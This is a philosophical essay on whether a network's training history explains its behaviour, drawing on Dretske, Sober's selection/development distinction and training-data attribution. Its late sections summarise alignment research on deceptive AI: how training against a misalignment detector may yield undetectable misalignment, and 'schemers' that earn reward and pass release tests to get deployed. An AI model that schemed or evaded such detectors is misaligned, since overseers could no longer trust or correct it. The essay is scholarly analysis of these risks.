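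Dretske's supporters could reply that the typed state gains content at this point, since training has now kept it in control because of what it indicates. Bernache describes theories that allow something like this. Ruth Millikan, for example, bases functions on effects that explain why a device has survived selection, and Shea counts outcomes that learning has stabilized. The suggestion is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of order. The state would get its content by surviving this round of training, so the content couldn't explain why the state survived. The content would exist before the next round, whose result would depend on that round's messages.

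Content could make a difference to later training in one way. Suppose an engineer studies the training records, finds that the state gained its influence by matching phishing labels, and freezes its weight before the filter trains on something else. She would have left the weight free to change if the records had shown that someone typed the weight in. The state's having the content Dretske describes is then part of why the connection lasts, and so is a structuring cause of later flags. But the content has this effect only because someone outside the filter looked up the state's history, so the case doesn't help explain how a rat's own beliefs could move its paw.

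## Whether a learning history explains particular actions or only dispositions

If Dretske could solve the problem of order, so that the content of C did explain why C came to cause M, he would have explained a disposition, which is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input. For example, the duke's upbringing explains why he has risen to his feet for queens all his adult life. But people who ask why someone did something usually have one occasion in mind, such as why the duke stood up this afternoon.

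Many critics of *Explaining Behavior* complained that Dretske had explained only why a type of belief causes one type of movement and not another. They wanted to know how a belief's content helps to cause a single movement on a single occasion. Dretske thought he had given the explanation people want. In the passage about the duke, which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, he wrote that when we explain behavior by someone's reasons "we are, I submit, always looking for a structuring cause".

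It seems too strong to say that a learning history always explains particular actions. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes a man who is getting on his bike to visit a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. He can later explain why he posted it by saying that he was on his way out and she asked. Something in his past may explain why he is disposed to do his wife favors, but he had the same disposition the day before, when he posted nothing.

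In 1989, Terence Horgan introduced the word "quausation", from the Latin *qua* ("as"), for a question about single events that suggests an argument against Dretske. Something in the duke's brain made him stand, but did it do so *as* a belief about the queen, or only as a physical event? Horgan later contributed "Actions, Reasons, and the Explanatory Role of Content" to *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), in which Dretske replied to every chapter.

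1. A reason explains an action only if its content makes a difference to what the person does on that occasion.
2. For Dretske, the content of C concerns how C gained control of M during learning.
3. Once C has that control, it will cause M on this occasion however it got the control.
4. So the content of C does not explain this action.

Step 3 is true, but using it to rule out learning as well would prove too much. On Ludwig's account of structuring causes, the installer's work is one cause of the heater coming on tonight. But her work can't explain why the heater came on tonight and not last night, because the same wires were there both nights.

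Dretske's account fits content less well than it fits learning. "He thought the queen had come in" seems to report something that happened to the duke this afternoon, and it would explain his movement just as well if he had mistaken a footman for her. Dretske can say that the internal state C triggered the movement by occurring this afternoon, and that C's content explains why C had that effect. But then only C's occurrence belongs to this afternoon, since its content belongs to the duke's past.

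In *Mental Contents in a World of Causes*, Carrie Figdor builds on Dretske's view that a piece of behavior is not identical to the movement it produces. Figdor extends this nonreductive treatment to beliefs and other mental states, and argues that their content can then play a causal role in each action. Figdor also argues, against Dretske, that contents can be triggering causes as well as structuring ones.

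It is hard to find a role for content in causing a network's particular outputs. Suppose an engineer types a weight into one message filter and an otherwise identical filter learns the same weight. Both give every message the same score, though only the second has a state with content in Dretske's sense. The weights and activations already account for the whole score. A defender of content's causal role could reply that a property may help cause an effect that would have occurred without it, as a second spark may help cause an explosion, but would still have to say what content contributes to the score.

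### One belief and many actions

Ludwig thinks even the disposition is harder to find than Dretske's examples suggest. Suppose I believe you have insulted me. If I'm timid, I may do nothing. If I have a temper, I may insult you back, hit you or start plotting to embarrass you in public, and next week I may react differently to another insult. Ludwig calls this the plasticity of behavior. A belief has effects only in combination with other beliefs and desires, so it has no typical effect M to which learning could have connected it. If learning did connect C to M, how it did so doesn't explain some other movement that C now causes.

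Dretske could say that learning gives C a role in which it causes different movements depending on what other states are present. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement couldn't produce such a role, and he doubts that there is a coherent alternative to simple reinforcement. An animal's desires respond only to stimuli that reach it, such as the taste of food. These stimuli count as rewards regardless of what distant state of affairs C indicates, so it is unclear how C's role could come to suit its content.

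For networks, at least, gradient descent looks like a reasonable substitute. A customer-service model might have a state C that equals 1 when the user insults the model and 0 otherwise. State P equals 1 when the system prompt asks for polite replies, and R equals 1 when it asks for reports of abuse. One hidden unit computes C + P − 1.5 and makes an apology more likely. Another computes C + R − 1.5 and makes a report more likely. Each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative.

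If C and P are active and R isn't, the apology unit is at 0.5 and the report unit is at zero. An insult then produces an apology. If R is active instead of P, the same insult produces a report. During training, an example with an insult and P changes the weight from C to the apology unit but not the weight from C to the report unit, because the report unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. So training can change what C does in one setting without changing what it does in another, and C ends up with a role.

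It is easier to explain here than it was for Ludwig's animals how the role comes to suit C's content. The people who wrote or rated the training replies could recognize an insult, and their judgments affected the weights, just as the labelers' judgments about fraud affected the filter's weights.

Researchers can test whether real language models have states with such varied effects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model gives three reports of a probability, such as a number and a rating on a scale, and makes thirteen yes-or-no decisions. A statistical model is used to infer a single underlying quantity from the reports alone and predict all the decisions from it, and then to do the reverse, from the decisions to the reports. If both predictions succeed, the language model's outputs vary together much as a person's words and actions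 do when they come from one belief. Success wouldn't show how training produced the quantity, or even that one activation carries it.

Plasticity is a problem for Dretske's account of dispositions. Ludwig's example of a person who has existed for only five minutes challenges Dretske's view of what people are asking when they ask why someone acted, because we would still explain that person's actions by reasons. One could object that the example begs the question by assuming that someone without a history can have beliefs. Ludwig replies in a note that we can easily imagine explaining this person's actions, and that this is itself prima facie evidence against Dretske.

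It seems to be good evidence that people who ask "Why did he do that?" aren't usually asking for facts about learning, but it is weaker evidence that content doesn't depend on history. A person can complain that the Picasso in the hall is crooked without caring who painted it, although it wouldn't be a Picasso if someone else had painted it.

### Actions that make sense only together

Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, grants for the sake of argument that Dretske can explain individual pieces of behavior. He thinks the theory still has trouble with longer sequences of actions, which may be coherent in a way that no single action is. The actions may all contribute to a goal, or they may make sense only if we suppose that the agent will reach it.

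Hilbert uses "chaining" for one source of coherence, in which an organism's internal structure fits its surroundings so well that each step leads to the next. A bird might pick up a twig because it sees one, fly to the nest because it has a twig in its beak, and push the twig into place because the nest is in front of it. Dretske could explain each link by learning (or evolution), and the coherence of the whole would come from how the bird's surroundings are arranged. It is harder to explain this way why someone packs sunscreen during a snowstorm, because nothing in the snow triggers the action. Packing it makes sense because she expects to be on a beach by Thursday.

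Language models write in a way that looks much like chaining, since each new word becomes part of the input that triggers the next. When a model writes a computer program, it may load a library of statistical functions in the first line and call one of them forty lines later. This could be chaining, in which the first line helps trigger the later call. Or some activation at the first line may already have carried information about the later calculation. The finished program looks the same either way, so researchers would have to examine the activations to find out. Training is the structuring cause in both cases, but in the second it has produced a state that anticipates a later step, and an account of why each word follows the last would miss that.

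### Why this request and not that one

Much of the disagreement about particular actions comes from not stating the alternative to the action being explained. "Why did the duke stand up?" might mean "Why did he stand rather than whistle?", and then his upbringing is a good answer. It might also mean "Why did he stand rather than stay in his chair?", and then we should mention the queen. Ludwig says that reasons explain why "this bit of behavior occurred rather than some other or none", which combines the two questions. Dretske's structuring causes are suited to explaining why this behavior occurred rather than some other, and his triggering causes to explaining why it occurred rather than none.

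Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it explains why one thing happened rather than another. Such an explanation has to cite something that differs between the two cases. Suppose a language model answers someone who asks how to pick the lock on her own shed, but refuses someone who asks about a neighbor's shed. Both requests went to the same model, with the same weights and training, so these can't explain why the responses differed. The explanation must be in the requests.

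| Question | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this request rather than that one? | Training and weights | The request |
| Why does this model refuse such requests when another answers them? | The request | Training, and so the weights |
| Why did the model refuse this time when it answered last time? | Request, training and weights | The random draws |

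Training still plays a part in the first row. The words "my neighbor's" affect the output only if the model's weights respond to them, and a model without the relevant fine-tuning might have answered both people. An engineer can find out which words made the difference by changing them one at a time and rerunning the model, without using the training data. Why those words make a difference is a question about training.

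The relevant difference may be trivial. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on problems about causes and effects, and found that seemingly arbitrary changes in context and framing altered the accuracy of both. So the correct explanation of why a model got one problem right and a similar one wrong can be that the second mentioned a different setting. This explanation is unsatisfying because it doesn't tell us why the setting matters.

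### The same request on two days

Even the full input may not explain why a language model did one thing rather than another. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request about locks with probability 0.7 and otherwise answers it, and that the choice is made in a single draw. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below 0.7. If the number is 0.41 on Monday and 0.82 on Tuesday, the model refuses the request on Monday and answers the same request on Tuesday.

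Training explains why the probability of a refusal was 0.7 on both days. It can't explain why Tuesday differed from Monday, because the training was the same. If the company runs the request 100 times, it should expect about 70 refusals, and roughly 19 out of 20 such batches will have between 61 and 79. Training explains the approximate total but not which runs were refusals.

Even the 0.7 probability of refusal isn't entirely due to training. Whoever runs the model can set its temperature, a number that controls how even the probabilities are. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 become about 0.77 and 0.23 at a temperature of 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the refusal becomes practically certain. Someone who changed the temperature last week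 is therefore part of the reason for the current probabilities, although nobody retrained the model.

Training can make a difference to a single output. Suppose the probability of a refusal would have been 0.3 without a certain set of fine-tuning examples. We can keep the random number used in sampling fixed and ask what the model would have output without those examples.

- If the number is below 0.3, the model refuses with or without those examples.
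- If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, the model refuses only because of them.
- If it is above 0.7, the model answers with or without them.

Monday's number was 0.41, so without those examples the model would have answered. They are a structuring cause of that very refusal. Among all the model's refusals of this request, 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57%, depend on the examples in this way. An engineer who didn't save Monday's random number could say only that there was a 57% chance that the examples made the difference. Methods that estimate what a training example contributed to a single output usually measure its effect on the output's probability, which leaves out the draw. (With more than two possible outputs, what would have happened can also depend on the order in which the program lists them, so this test is partly about the program.)

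A real answer involves hundreds of random draws, and an early one can change the odds for the rest. Suppose a model writes out some reasoning before it answers, as many do. Half the time the reasoning happens to be about burglary, and the model then refuses with a probability of 0.95. The other half of the time it is about lost keys, and the model refuses with a probability of 0.45. The overall probability of refusal is still 0.7. But if the reasoning on Tuesday was about lost keys, that is a substantial part of why the model answered. The variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the difference between the two kinds of reasoning accounts for 0.0625 of it, or about 30%. The other 70% comes from draws made after the reasoning was complete.

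*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses a similar design to separate the two sources of variation. For each of 30 cases, it samples five passages of reasoning from the model and then five answers from each passage, which gives 750 answers per model and subject area. Each answer estimates a probability, and the paper measures the share of the variation within a case that the shared passage accounts for. An engineer could use this method on refusals to tell whether "because of what it had just written" explains much. It wouldn't explain why the model wrote that passage on that run, which is again partly due to chance.

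### Prompts unlike anything in training

Plasticity also raises the question of whether Dretske's account can explain behavior that the learner has never produced before. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk complained that it couldn't. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended the account to novel behavior but denied that this was impossible, and said that chapter 6 of his 1988 book was about doing so.

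Training can explain a network's response to something new. Suppose a small phishing filter is trained on emails that have a jumbled link, a request for a password, or neither, but never both. The phishing rate was 38% among emails with only the link, 27% among those with only the request, and 8% among those with neither. A filter with one logistic unit can match these rates with a weight of 2 for the link, 1.5 for the request and a bias of −2.5. For a new email with both features, the sum is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. If the threshold for flagging is 0.7, the filter flags this email, although it would have let through one with either feature alone.

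No training email resembled this one closely enough to explain the flag by itself. The emails with links explain one weight, and the emails with requests explain the other. The rest of the explanation is that the designers built the filter to add its inputs. So the structuring cause of this flag includes the filter's design as well as its training data.

Suppose the designers had added a third weight that counts only when both features are present. Training would never have changed it, because the combination never occurred. If it started at −3, the sum for the new email would be −2, the probability would be about 0.12, and the filter would let the message through. The random starting value would decide the outcome, so it would be misleading to say that the filter let the message through because of its training. A large network may have many weights and combinations of weights that training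 barely constrained, and an unusual prompt might depend on them more than an ordinary one does.

Language models can nevertheless respond sensibly to unfamiliar prompts. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models to write in invented languages that combined rare features with features found in no known language. The prompts described the languages' rules but gave no examples of the output. For each rule, the researchers collected 50 outputs from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model with its reasoning turned on or off. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a difficult translation.

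Zimmerman and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that a model's behavior is explained entirely by which words tend to occur near each other in its training text. The results are early, and the researchers claim only that such abstraction sometimes occurs. But they chose tasks in which familiar patterns of words often pointed to the wrong output, so a history of only those patterns would explain the failures better than the successes. The successes must still come from training, since an untrained network couldn't have produced them. They seem to come from having learned to follow descriptions in general, which nobody could discover by looking for training texts that resemble the prompt. Familiar patterns still strongly constrained what the models wrote in these experiments.

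### How training frequencies predict success

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues made an early and well-known attempt to predict a model's successes and failures from its training. They reasoned that a system trained on Internet text by autoregression (next-word prediction) should do better when the task is common in that text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on mechanical tasks, where probability ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

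| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

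One pair of prompts comes close to a controlled comparison. Both ask GPT-4 to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12, but the two are equally hard to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

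A training history can help explain why a model responded differently to two particular prompts, by explaining why a difference in the input had the effect it did. GPT-4 failed on one cipher but not the other. The trigger's contribution to the explanation is the difference in shift between the prompts. That difference presumably mattered because the training text contained much more of one cipher than of the other.

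The probability of the answer can't fully explain any single success, because GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the cipher messages whose answers were probable sentences. The researchers also estimated how common each task was on the Internet, not in GPT-4's own training data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the work as an example of explaining a system by the problem it has to solve, which seems right. The evidence supports a claim about the kind of training GPT-4 had, but it doesn't identify which documents made the model better at a particular cipher.

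Frequency may not explain every such pattern either. In the experiment with 46 models, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that, even after accounting for how common and predictable the wording was, a model's results predicted which problems people would get wrong. Something besides the wording's frequency apparently made the same problems hard for models and people.

OpenAI's o1 was a useful test of the original explanation because OpenAI had trained it differently. Besides learning from text, it had learned by reinforcement to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on an early version. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more text when the answer was improbable.

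In o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. It scored 100% on the common task of forming acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% when it used the second letters. But a gap can't show up when a model gets nearly everything right, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When messages were less probable, it also decoded the common shift of 13 better than the shift of 12.

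McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning. They assume that o1 was also trained to predict the next word, and they attribute its remaining sensitivity to probability to that training. The assumption is plausible, though OpenAI had not published the details. They suggest that the sensitivity could arise either as o1 writes its reasoning or as it chooses between lines of reasoning. The accuracy figures apply only to GPT-4 and the 2024 version of o1, and stronger models have since replaced both. A gap that disappears on easy problems and returns on harder ones may be difficult to find in a newer model until someone writes problems that the model often gets wrong.

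## Selection and development as explanations of one model's traits

Training sometimes only partly explains why a released model behaves as it does, because its developers may have chosen it from several versions. Suppose that a company's model readily admits when it doesn't know an answer. Something in its training may have taught it to do this. The company may also have tested all its versions and released one that did. Both explanations can be true, but the training explains how that version acquired the trait, while the company's choice explains why the released model is one that has it.

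Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the difference between selection and developmental explanations in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The entry test explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam could already read that well before he was admitted because his teachers or parents had taught him. Explaining the group's reading level by who got in is a selection explanation, while explaining how Sam learned to read is a developmental explanation because it accounts for how one individual came to have a trait.

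Sober thought that natural selection works like the entry test. It can explain why the giraffe population consists of long-necked animals, but a particular giraffe has a long neck because of the genes it inherited and how it grew. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, carefully states the claim as being that selection can't explain why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits".

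### Whether natural selection explains individuals

Many philosophers found this hard to accept. Karen Neander replied in 1988 and 1995 that Sober had overlooked cumulative selection, in which each round of selection affects what can arise in the next. Suppose that a trait requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a thousand. If neither has spread, they occur together in about one birth in a million. If the first is useful by itself and selection spreads it to the whole population, the second completes the trait in about one birth in a thousand. Selection has then made the trait more likely to appear at all. An entry test has no such effect, because turning one child away doesn't help the next applicant to read.

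In 1995, Sober answered with an example of a very small population, which Helgeson (2015) sets out in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. Organism 1 has trait b and organism 2 has trait B. Selection favors b, so organism 1 survives and produces organism 3 without a mate. If selection had favored B, organism 2 would have survived and produced organism 4. Selection therefore explains why organism 3 exists rather than organism 4. But it doesn't explain why organism 3 has b rather than B, because organism 3 would not have existed if selection had favored B.

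In 1999, Mohan Matthen changed the example so that the two possible offspring share a parent. An organism mates with a partner of one type, but under different selection it would have mated with a partner of another type. Sober has to deny that its offspring would then have been the same individual with a different trait. Matthen and Joel Pust traced this denial to origin essentialism, the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that nobody could have had different parents. Sober's claim about biology therefore depended on metaphysics, which looked like an embarrassment for him.

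Helgeson argues that Sober's critics depend on metaphysics just as much. To show that selection explains why a giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one, they must describe a history in which that same giraffe has a short neck, and say what makes it the same giraffe. In everyday cases we rely on continuity. A man who says he might have finished a half-marathon if he had trained harder is talking about himself, because the runner he imagines shares his past until the training changed. Evolutionary cases lack this shared past. If selection had differed a hundred generations ago, we could trace a short-necked giraffe back to its conception without reaching any animal that actually lived.

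The choice of substitute also matters. Helgeson imagines explaining why he arrived at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 by saying that he woke up that morning instead of dying in the night. When someone asks how he could have died and still arrived at 9:30, he points to footage of his colleague Charlotte coming in at that time. The explanation fails because the person in the footage is Charlotte, not Helgeson.

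Helgeson suggests that the critics may only want to explain why a giraffe has a long neck, not why that same giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one. In that case, they don't contradict Sober. His 2013 paper likewise argues that one critic, Bence Nanay, doesn't address Sober's position. Stegmann's *What can natural selection explain?* claims that selection can explain a particular kind of fact about individuals and their traits, and that studies of small-scale evolution rely on such explanations. Helgeson's compromise seems reasonable, but it concedes that Sober is right about the question he actually asked. It also suggests a useful test for networks, since a network has a continuous history from its starting weights to its release.

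### Why Dretske thought evolution gives no one reasons

Dretske needed Sober's distinction because of cases like that of moths that take evasive action when they hear a bat's high-pitched calls. A state C in the moth's nervous system indicates that a bat is near and causes the movement M that gets the moth out of the way. The moth doesn't learn this. But selection presumably favored moths in which a bat-indicating state controlled flight, so evolution may seem to have recruited C much as learning recruits an indicator in a rat.

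Dretske denied that this gives the moth a reason for what it does. Selection explains why today's moths are ones in which C causes M, but C causes M in this moth because its genes built it that way. They would have done so even if no bat had come near it, so what C indicates in this moth's life has made no difference to what C does. In the rat, by contrast, C causes M because of what C indicated during that rat's training.

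By the same reasoning, Mayr was wrong to cite evolution as a cause of one warbler's departure from New Hampshire. Evolution can explain why warblers leave in late summer, but that particular warbler left because of its genes, its growth and the weather.

Philosophers who base content on evolution can't easily deny that selection explains the traits of individuals. Helgeson notes that the project of Neander, Ruth Millikan and others requires it to. If selection does explain them, Dretske loses part of his argument. He could still say that the states whose indications mattered belonged to the moth's ancestors, whereas the rat's own state indicated the light while the rat was learning. That difference doesn't depend on whether the moth could have had other parents.

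### Which parts of training select

Gradient descent, which changes a single network, resembles the rat's learning in this respect. But developers combine it with several kinds of choosing.

| Process | What the process chooses among | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on fixed examples | Nothing | Yes |
| Releasing the best of several training runs | Networks | No |
| Releasing the best checkpoint of one run | Stages of one network | No |
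| Showing the user the best of several answers | Outputs | No |
| Rejection sampling, then fine-tuning | Outputs | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs | Yes |

Training runs can differ in their random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. Choosing the best model from such runs is the purest case of an entry test, because every model has finished developing before anyone chooses.

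Choosing among checkpoints is less straightforward. Suppose a network admits ignorance at step 50,000 and has lost the habit by step 80,000. If the company releases the earlier checkpoint, its choice does seem to explain why this network has the habit rather than lacking it. Both checkpoints belong to one continuous history, so they are the same network at different stages of training, and the company's choice determined where that network's development stopped.

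In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers and people or a program keep the good ones, which developers can then use to fine-tune the model. Suppose the model admits ignorance in 20 of 100 answers to questions it can't answer. The judges keep three quarters of these and a quarter of the other 80, which leaves 15 answers that admit ignorance and 20 that don't. If fine-tuning makes the model imitate the kept answers exactly, it will admit ignorance 43% of the time. A second round brings this to 69% and a third to 87%, because each round triples the odds.

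This selection of outputs looks like Neander's cumulative selection, since each round changes what the model is likely to write in the next. But it avoids the problem about identity, because the same model persists while its answers compete. If the judges had kept half of the answers of each kind, that same model would still admit ignorance 20% of the time. The selection of outputs is therefore part of a developmental explanation of the model, just as rewarding some of a rat's presses is part of how the rat developed.

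Reinforcement learning does this more gradually. The model takes an action, the program assigns a reward, and gradient descent makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Developers can also train several networks side by side and periodically overwrite the worst with copies of the best. This raises Sober's question again, because it is unclear whether an overwritten network has acquired a new trait or has ceased to exist.

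### One released model out of 100

Suppose a company trains 100 models on the same data with different random seeds. Twenty of them usually admit when they don't know an answer. The company tests all 100 for this and releases one of the 20, the model from run 37.

If the company had released a run at random, customers would have had a 0.2 probability of getting a model with the trait. The test raises that probability to 1, assuming it makes no mistakes. But the test had no effect on run 37, whose weights were already final when the company tested them.

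This is easy to miss because "the released model" can mean either whichever model the company releases or run 37 in particular, and the two meanings lead to different counterfactuals.

| If | then | Is this true? |
|---|---|---|
| the company had picked at random | the released model would probably have lacked the trait | Yes |
| the company had picked at random | run 37 would have lacked the trait | No |
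| run 37 had lacked the trait | the company would have released another run | Yes |
| run 37 had trained on different data | run 37 would have lacked the trait | It depends on the data |

Run 38 lacks the trait, but that doesn't show how run 37 could have lacked it. To find that out, the company would have to repeat run 37 with something changed. If it keeps the starting weights and removes some of the training examples, the shared starting point gives us good reason to call the result run 37 with different training. If it also changes the starting weights, the two runs have no common past, so it is harder to say whether the result is still run 37 or another model. Engineers will rarely care about that distinction, but they should care which change affected the trait.

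The data and the seed also explain different things. Runs 37 and 38 trained on the same data, so the seed explains why only one of them admits ignorance. But the data helps explain why 20 of the 100 runs had the trait rather than none. If different data had given each run only a 1% chance of developing the trait, there would have been about a 37% chance that none of the 100 had it, and the test would have had no run with the trait to select.

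A company could even select a network that had learned nothing. Suppose it generates 100 phishing filters with random weights, never trains them, and keeps the one that catches the most fraud. It keeps this filter because one of the filter's states happens to correlate with fraudulent links and raise the score. Like the weight that an engineer typed into the other filter, this filter's weights didn't come from learning, so it is in the same position as the moth.

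### Using a test to choose and using it to train

The difference matters a lot if the test is imperfect. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned model (roughly, one with the goals they intended). Only 10% of the ideas work. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

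Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are aligned, and that 9 of those 10 pass an alignment test, as do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers train models until one passes and discard the rest, the passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. They could instead put the test into the loss, so that training penalizes failure. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned one that passes. Training would then probably turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned would stay near 10%.

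He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people who speak no French look up the translation. Alice's question, like Sober's entry test, doesn't change anyone's abilities, whereas people who see Bob's poster learn to translate one sentence but don't learn French.

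*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test might also produce more aligned models. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

*odds of alignment before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)*

and training can change both factors. Suppose that the reply's approach raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, while the share of misaligned models that pass rose from 10% to 60%. With 90% of aligned models still passing, a model that passes would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which beats MacDermott's 50%. Whether anything like this happens depends on whether the test steers a model early, before its values become fixed, or merely teaches it to hide them.

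The reply also disputes that separate runs are independent. The same people, with the same data and misconceptions, may have come up with every idea on the list, so each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas also have less than a 10% chance of working. MacDermott acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and the test only doubles the odds, using it to choose a model gives about a 2% chance of getting an aligned one. These objections don't refute his point about the difference between choosing and training, but which one works better depends on his assumptions. Developers also use the results of one round of tests to plan the next round of training, so a test that began as a filter gradually becomes part of how later models develop.

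### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply the idea of selection inside a single network. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. One pattern might make a robot grab trash whenever it sees some nearby. If grabbing trash earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network produced the grabbing, and the pattern gains influence. We could measure that influence by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change. Mallen and Shlegeris predict that the patterns in control will tend to be those whose behavior caused training to favor them.

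This is consistent with Sober, even though it uses selection to explain a trait of one network, because the network corresponds to his classroom and the patterns to the children. Selection explains why rewarded patterns control the network, and a tendency to grab trash is a fact about which patterns are in control. So selection among patterns can explain an individual network's trait without explaining why any one pattern works as it does.

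The classroom comparison is imperfect because the entry test doesn't alter the children, whereas gradient descent strengthens a pattern and rewrites it in the same step. After thousands of steps, it may be impossible to tell whether an old pattern gained influence or a new one replaced it.

A more serious limitation is that very different motivations can be equally successful in training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds.

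- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected with being selected.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as power, and earns reward so that its developers will deploy it.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together earn a high reward.

In the ideal case, all three behave identically during training, so selection on behavior can't explain why a developer got one rather than another. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest several other explanations, including what the model learned in pretraining and a possible bias toward simpler or faster computations. They also see a reason to expect schemers in the fact that so many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. The objection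 is right, because having many variants doesn't make a goal likelier if training almost never produces it.

The order of events during training matters too. A model caught cheating a few times early on might never try it again, even though a subtler way of cheating would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating simply because they never tried them. They concede that if the outcome of training depends heavily on such accidents, their theoretical model "isn't going to be very helpful at predicting AI motivations". Explaining why a trained model has its motives would then require what Sober calls a developmental explanation.

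Developers select again when they test the finished model. They might offer it a high reward for doing something harmful, which would expose a model that wants only reward. A competent schemer would be more likely to pass, since failing could prevent its deployment. Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait itself cause success, from selection *of* a trait that merely accompanies success. Release tests select for passing, so there is selection of well-intentioned models only if they pass more often than the others.

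### How far training resembles evolution

People usually compare training with evolution to make a point about new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, observes that ancestral conditions favored human motives such as curiosity and the desire for status, and that these motives now lead people to live very differently from their ancestors. People who want status may collect followers on social media, although that behavior played no part in the evolution of the desire. Similarly, a motive that earned reward in training might lead a model to do something quite different once people use it.

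The warning is sound, but it doesn't depend on evolution. Any process that rewards behavior does not determine what the learner will do in circumstances that never arose during learning. Training never changed the phishing filter's third weight, so the filter has the same problem even though nobody selected it from a population.

Evolution becomes a worse comparison when people use it to predict particular drives. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that AI systems don't develop the drives of organisms by default, because training adjusts their parameters to do well at tasks rather than to survive on their own. That is a fair point about gradient descent, which would train a network to shut itself down as readily as to stay running if the loss favored it. The argument is weaker for the choice of which models to release, because that choice favors traits that make a model more likely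 to be released. But a company chooses among fairly few models, and the effects of its choices don't accumulate over a million generations.

The follow-up post adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment. It also says that its author had said too little about reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. Models that keep memories or exchange messages could likewise change during use. A developmental explanation would include both kinds of change.

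| Claim | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| Models on sale usually pass their makers' tests | Selection among networks |
| Patterns that earned reward tend to control heavily trained models | Selection among patterns |
| This model admits ignorance because judges preferred such answers | Development, through selection among its outputs |
| This model is a schemer and not a reward-seeker | Development, if both would have earned the same reward |

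Someone worried about a particular model will mostly want to know about that model's own traits, and this is where the comparison with evolution helps least. We can't infer that the model acquired a trait just because the trait would have been useful in training, just as we can't work out how one pupil learned to read from a school's requirement that its pupils can read.

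## Training-data attribution as a measure of what shaped a behavior

To find out how one model acquired a trait, its developers could train it again without some of the examples. Methods of training-data attribution estimate what would happen in such an experiment, usually without running it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of an example z as

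*influence of z = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained on everything except z)*

where m is any number that researchers can measure on the finished model, such as its loss on a test question or the probability that it refuses a request.

Attribution in this sense tests for structuring causes one training example at a time, since both models get the same test question and differ only in their training.

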